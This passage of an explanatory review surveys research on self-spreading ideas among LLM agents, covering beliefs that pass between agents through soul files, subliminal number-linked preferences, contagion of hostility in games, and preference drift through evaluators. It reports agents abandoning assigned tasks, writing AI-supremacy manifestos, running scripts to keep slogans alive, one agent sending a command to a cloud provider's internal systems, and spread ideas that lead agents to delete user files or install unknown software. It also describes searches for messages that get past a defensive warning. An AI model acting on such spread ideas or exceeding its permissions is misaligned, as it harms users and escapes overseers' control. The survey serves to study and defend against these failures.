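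The harmless beliefs were concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over people and the world dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany). Harmful beliefs generally spread less. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Concern for AI welfare spread in all of these models except DeepSeek, which failed to write to its memory file, apparently because it lacked the skill.

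The beliefs also changed what the agents did. A group of Haiku agents abandoned their tasks to write software for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote manifestos and often set up scripts to keep their slogans on the computer. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's internal systems. Agents that began without this belief also discussed how to isolate teammates who would not join.

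Much of this spread came directly from the planted agent, which could write to everyone. When the researchers let it write to only one teammate, which could then write to the rest, few agents adopted the belief, mainly because it did not get past that teammate. The coding experiment is therefore good evidence that one agent can convince several others, but much weaker evidence that those agents pass the belief on.

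### Surviving between sessions

A second experiment tested onward spread directly. The agents' software resembled OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, in which each agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its character and aims. The software loads this soul file into the system prompt at the start of every session. The experiment ran as follows:

1. An agent with the idea in its soul file meets an agent without it. Each has 10 turns and may send messages, take other actions or ignore its partner.
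2. The software erases both agents' contexts and leaves their files in place.
3. A judge model checks whether the second agent's files now contain the idea, along with directions likely to make the agent pass it on.
4. Each new adopter starts a fresh session and meets agents that have never come across the idea.

The number of meetings in each round was fixed, so the share that succeeded gives an estimate of p for that round.

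For this test the researchers mostly used ideas that call for an action. One idea had agents write a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another had them secretly mark a programmer's files, a third had them delete files from a user's home directory, and a fourth had them install software from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. After a small early drop, p stayed roughly constant from round to round. Not every adopter carried out the action, as some inspected the unknown software before running it. An idea that had agents give away secrets failed completely on Haiku.

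The place where an agent stored the idea made a large difference.

| Where the agent kept the idea | Passed it on | Failed to present it | Partner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Soul file, written by the agent (88% of adopters) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file (12% of adopters) | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from agents that never raised the subject. Among those that did, 71% succeeded when the idea was in the soul file and 55% when it was elsewhere. An agent sees the text in its soul file before it writes anything, but it has to open its other files and then decide to act on them. However, the agents chose where to put the idea, and those that kept it out of the soul file may have been less convinced by it. Moving the same text from one file to the other would show how much the location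 matters.

Deleting suspicious notes may not remove their influence. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents running on the older GPT-4o mini kept notes after reading either toxic or neutral text. Even notes that an automatic filter rated clean had a small but statistically clear effect on later behaviour.

### How ideas change on the way

Papadopoulos and colleagues also sent beliefs through ten rounds of meetings. After each round, they asked the adopters questions that would bring out the original belief, such as how to shut down a group of outdated AI agents, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. An agent stayed in the experiment as long as its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if that no longer resembled the original belief.

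Some beliefs kept most of their content over ten rounds, but many did not. A demand for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real. A message about depending on American technology became one about depending on Linux and a common type of processor. The belief in AI supremacy came to include the advice to be resourceful and direct, which comes from OpenClaw's standard soul file.

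The ideas change because agents retell them in their own words, tending to drop the parts they are less likely to accept, and mix them with instructions they already have. Ideas that agents copied word for word changed much less. In one comparison, one belief faded and another lasted, but both spread equally well, so an idea can keep spreading after it loses its original meaning. It would then no longer serve the purpose of whoever planted it, but a company monitoring only for the original message would also miss it.

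The messages had a recognisable style, with much talk of resonance, consciousness, persistence and networks of "nodes". This style comes largely from what models associate with spreading ideas, rather than from the search selecting messages that spread well. When the researchers had the same model write new messages without selection, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the selected ones, and 29% used the language of resonance, compared with 22%. The style also seems to help messages spread a little, especially when they carry harmful beliefs.

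The researchers looked for this association inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen 3.5 model, by deriving a direction that separates messages in this style from plain ones. It lay close to the directions for characters such as an oracle and an echo, and far from those for a student and, in Qwen, an assistant. This resembles the Assistant Axis and suggests that a model that takes up such a message also moves away from its usual character. Steering along the direction made both models contact other agents more often. However, the plain messages may have contained weaker appeals to spread, so the direction may partly encode the appeal rather than the style.

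### What stopped the spread

The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of the soul file. It warned the agent that some agents carried ideas that can spread from agent to agent, and told it to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. Hardly any agents with this warning adopted any of the four actions. Some persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea from its own file.

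Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched for messages that could get past the warning. They tried more than 150 on Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one meeting. The warning probably works so well because it describes an explicit request to pass something on, which these messages needed in order to spread. It would be less effective against an influence that makes no such request. A company would also want to know whether warned agents still forward legitimate notices, such as one saying that a server is about to go down.

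Warning only some of the agents can be enough. If a share v of them never adopt the idea, the reproduction number falls to (1 − v) × k × p, and it drops below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/(k × p)

With a p of 0.55 and ten meetings per adopter, 82% of the agents would need the warning.

Other circumstances lowered adoption without stopping it. When agents had coding tasks, those that adopted an idea often worked on their project files and didn't mention it. This is weaker protection than a refusal, because the idea is still in the soul file and the agent may act on it in a session with less work. Agents also adopted less when their instructions presented the meeting as part of a social network, because they trusted messages from strangers less. A colourful personality did not protect against the four actions, and one agent playing a pirate stayed in character while agreeing to everything. Agents whose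 soul file contained only a note that their soul was not yet defined were more likely to adopt the ideas than agents with tasks.

Resistance depended as much on the model as on the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the idea was already in its soul file, and it removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so with an undefined soul. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the four actions as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so general ability is a poor guide to resistance. The researchers had tuned the messages to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and other models might be more vulnerable to messages made for them. However, a search for messages that would work on Sonnet 4.6 failed. The three main developers have since released newer models, which these tests do not cover.

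### Social networks for agents

To see whether such ideas could spread in public, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Agents had to spread the idea through posts instead of direct messages, and the same search found nothing that worked. Agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts distracted them, and when an agent adopted an idea, its post about the idea was too diluted to convince others. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, relied partly on ordinary malware that changed the soul file directly.

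The researchers also searched about 1.4 million real Moltbook posts from before 19 March 2026. They removed one large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts. They then selected 35,000 of these by keyword and had a model judge them. The model classified about 2,000, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

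Several ideas looked less successful once the researchers checked who was posting. The most prominent was an appeal to post in a particular forum and repeat the appeal each time. Seven accounts that posted at matching intervals had produced most of the activity. Some other agents responded, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet. If the idea had been passing from agent to agent, it should have continued without those accounts.

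A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a little while after that agent slowed down. The religion was also popular among people online, so human owners may have told their agents about it.

This is reasonable evidence that no openly self-promoting idea spread widely on Moltbook in that period. But the researchers call their analysis rough, and a keyword search would miss an idea that spread without an explicit appeal, or one whose wording had changed as much as some did in the ten-round experiment.

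Even where such ideas can spread, an attacker may have little use for them. In a coding team, controlling one agent can already give access to the shared computer, and on a social network, flooding the site with posts is simpler. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the present threat limited. They expect more danger inside companies where only a few agents have contact with the outside and the agent with valuable permissions is several steps away from them. Removing the ideas there could also be difficult, since one overlooked soul file might be enough to restart the spread.

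### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

The mind viruses studied so far are visible in the messages, but *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines a preference that is not. The method relies on the fact that telling a language model to love a certain three-digit number can make it more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. Telling one model to love 613, for example, makes it more likely to name lions. Researchers do not fully understand why this happens, and the link between numbers and animals differs from model to model.

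Six agents formed a chain, each reading a message from the one before. The first had instructions to love a number linked to a particular animal and to share that love. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal, and discarded the few conversations (under 1%) in which any agent had mentioned the linked animal. Because talking about any number can change the answer, they repeated the experiment with random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents running the small model Qwen2.5 7B chose the linked animal after a conversation about its number than after one about a random number, averaged over ten linked numbers.

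| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The effect generally weakened along the chain, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. But the agents further down had no instruction to love a number, and the number reached them only through their neighbour's message, so the preference did pass from one agent to the next.

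The large multiples in the paper are less dramatic than they look because the starting rate was very low. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as the model does without any conversation. No rate can exceed 100%, so the starting rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent's rate was 9.4 times the starting rate, so it was under 1%.

*Thought Virus* bases its claim of a safety risk on a second test, with three agents and 684 questions about common misconceptions. The test compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to false ones. By the third agent, average accuracy was 74.2% with the first kind and 73.8% with the second, a difference of about three questions. The model had scored 78.7% before any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy roughly ten times as much as the choice of number did. The paper's original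 subtitle includes the phrase "viral misalignment", but the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML has a more fitting one, *Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*.

A filter that searches messages for the animal would find nothing, but these agents wrote enthusiastically about a number unrelated to their work, which a person or a monitor could easily notice. The link between number and animal also differs between models, so in a mixed group the number might spread without the preference for lions. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

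### Hostility picked up in games

Dealing with a hostile partner may also make a model less cooperative, even if the partner is not trying to convert it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play three-player games, each with five rounds of talk followed by a choice. In one game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. If neither cooperates, each gets 1. The model answered yes-or-no questionnaires about twelve traits before the game and again afterward, with the whole game still in its context.

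The system prompt described the player under study only as a competitive game player. In some games, its two opponents also had this prompt. In others, one opponent's prompt added that it valued cooperation and honesty, and the other's told it to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in agreement with four antisocial traits, including psychopathy and the belief that the ends justify the means.

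| Model | Same prompt for all | One malicious opponent | Malicious opponent, prompt repeated | Malicious opponent, prompt and trait reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even when no player had instructions to behave badly, so part of the change comes from playing a competitive game. Only the difference between the first two columns can be due to the malicious opponent. That difference is about 25 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek and 1 or 2 for the others. Chang and colleagues call the whole effect "misalignment contagion", but they showed only that players were influenced, and did not test whether the influence spreads from a changed player to others.

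Repeating the system prompt before every reply made matters worse in most cases. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt leaves out much of a model's character, such as its usual agreeableness. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt opened with the words "You are a competitive game player", so each repetition was also a reminder to compete. Repeating an instruction to be honest might have had the opposite effect.

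Their remedy reminds the model of its own traits, which the prompt leaves out. Before the game, they find the traits for which the model agrees with at least 85% of the statements. During the game, they follow the repeated prompt with one or more of those statements, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. This removed the antisocial change in DeepSeek and reduced it in Llama to about the level of a game with no malicious player. The remedy requires no access to the model's activations, and in three of the four models, players with the reminder won more often than players with only the repeated prompt.

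The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reminders come from the same set of statements as the questionnaires. A model that has just read that it values kindness will probably say it does when asked. Chang and colleagues could check this by comparing how often players with and without the reminder betray a partner who cooperates.

### Preferences passed on through evaluations

Agents often judge each other's work, and an evaluator's preferences could spread through its verdicts even if it never states them. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tested this with three agents that could answer in five ways, such as step by step or with evidence. Software chose among these ways using a weight for each. In each round, an agent gave two answers, an evaluator picked the better one, and the software raised the weight of the winning approach by 8% and lowered the other's by 4%. The model itself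 never changed, so any acquired preference existed only in these weights.

Liu measured contagion by how far the weights w moved in 20 rounds:

γ = |w after − w before| / |w before|

For agents that all ran on one DeepSeek model, γ averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. These numbers multiply when a preference passes along a chain of agents, so on average only about 1% of it is left after three steps. When every agent evaluated every other, the variety of approaches shrank by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

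γ measures movement in any direction, so weights that drift at random from their starting point also count as contagion. Liu tested this by replacing the evaluators with coin flips. In one comparison, the average γ was 0.13 with coin flips and 0.20 with the real evaluators. In another, it was 0.17 with coin flips and 0.15 with the real evaluators. Neither difference was statistically significant.

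Liu argues that the pattern across the whole network is still informative, and combines the values of γ into a single number that should be above 1 if preferences build up. But the calculation sets each agent's influence on itself at 1, so any contagion, including false contagion, raises the result. The result was about 1.19 for coin flips, 1.30 for a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, and 1.39 for DeepSeek alone.

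Replacing one evaluator with a majority vote of three reduced γ by 69% on average over four runs. In the run that Liu describes in detail, however, γ fell from 0.26 to 0.07, which is lower than coin flips produced, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction is due to weaker influence and how much to luck. A better measure would count only movement towards the approach that the evaluator prefers. Coin flips would then average zero, and any remaining movement would be due to the evaluator. Using several judges is still a sensible precaution, because it reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks.
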